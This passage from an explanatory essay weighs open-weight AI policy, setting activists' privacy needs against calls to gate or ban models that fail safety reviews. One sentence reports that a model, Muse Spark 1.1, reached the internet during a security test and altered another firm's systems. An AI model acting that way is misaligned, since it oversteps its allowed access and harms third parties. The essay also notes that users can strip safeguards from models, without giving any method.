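Gladstein (2026) makes a different case for openness in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI. An activist who plans a protest with a closed model sends the plan to a company, whose records a government can demand or a spy can steal. Closed models also usually require a bank card, which billions of people lack. An activist who downloads a model avoids both problems.

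Identity checks would bring back much of the danger by creating a record of who had asked for the model, even if an independent service kept that record.

Activists and regulators are mostly concerned with different models, so their goals conflict less than they might. Activists need models that run on a laptop or phone, which Kimi K3 can't, and they don't need virus design tools. A regulator could leave small general-purpose models ungated and lose little security for now. This will become harder as small models improve, and Gladstein already finds phone-sized models too weak for activists' needs.

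### Restricting models that fail a safety review

Some people want firmer action than Anthropic has proposed. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" at all, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't keep up with a ransomware gang that can change tactics in a week.

MacCarthy, who wants to ban models that fail a safety review, argues that it makes little sense for the US government's voluntary programme to leave out open models. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another firm's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt the newer model from the same tests.

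One objection is that users can strip the safeguards from an open model after it passes testing. MacCarthy replies that people can remove closed models' safeguards too. This reply underrates the difference, because the developer of a closed model can repair it or cut off the user. A better answer is to test the open model with its safeguards removed, since an attacker would use that version.

MacCarthy would also make passing the review a condition of selling in the United States, which would give foreign developers a reason to cooperate. That could work on companies that want American customers, but less well on a developer that gives away its weights and has nothing to sell there.

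### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are factual. Researchers can test whether open models match a restricted one, and can use records of attacks and repairs to judge whether wide access has helped attackers or defenders more. The answers may differ by subject. The signatories' argument is strongest for software, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it the same week. Knowing about a weakness in the human immune system does not repair it, so Amodei's worry is strongest for biology.

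Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the evidence. R Street and the signatories count American leadership in AI as a benefit, but a regulator in Brazil has no reason to. Gladstein gives great weight to the privacy of people under authoritarian rule, while someone who fears a pandemic may accept less privacy to reduce that risk slightly. The signatories want evidence of harm before the government acts, while MacCarthy wants evidence that a model is safe before its developer releases it. Their disagreement is partly about whether it is worse to restrict a harmless model or to release a dangerous one that nobody can recall.

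Two regulators could therefore accept the same four-month estimate and reach opposite decisions if they disagree about whether four months of repairs justify making thousands of researchers apply for access.
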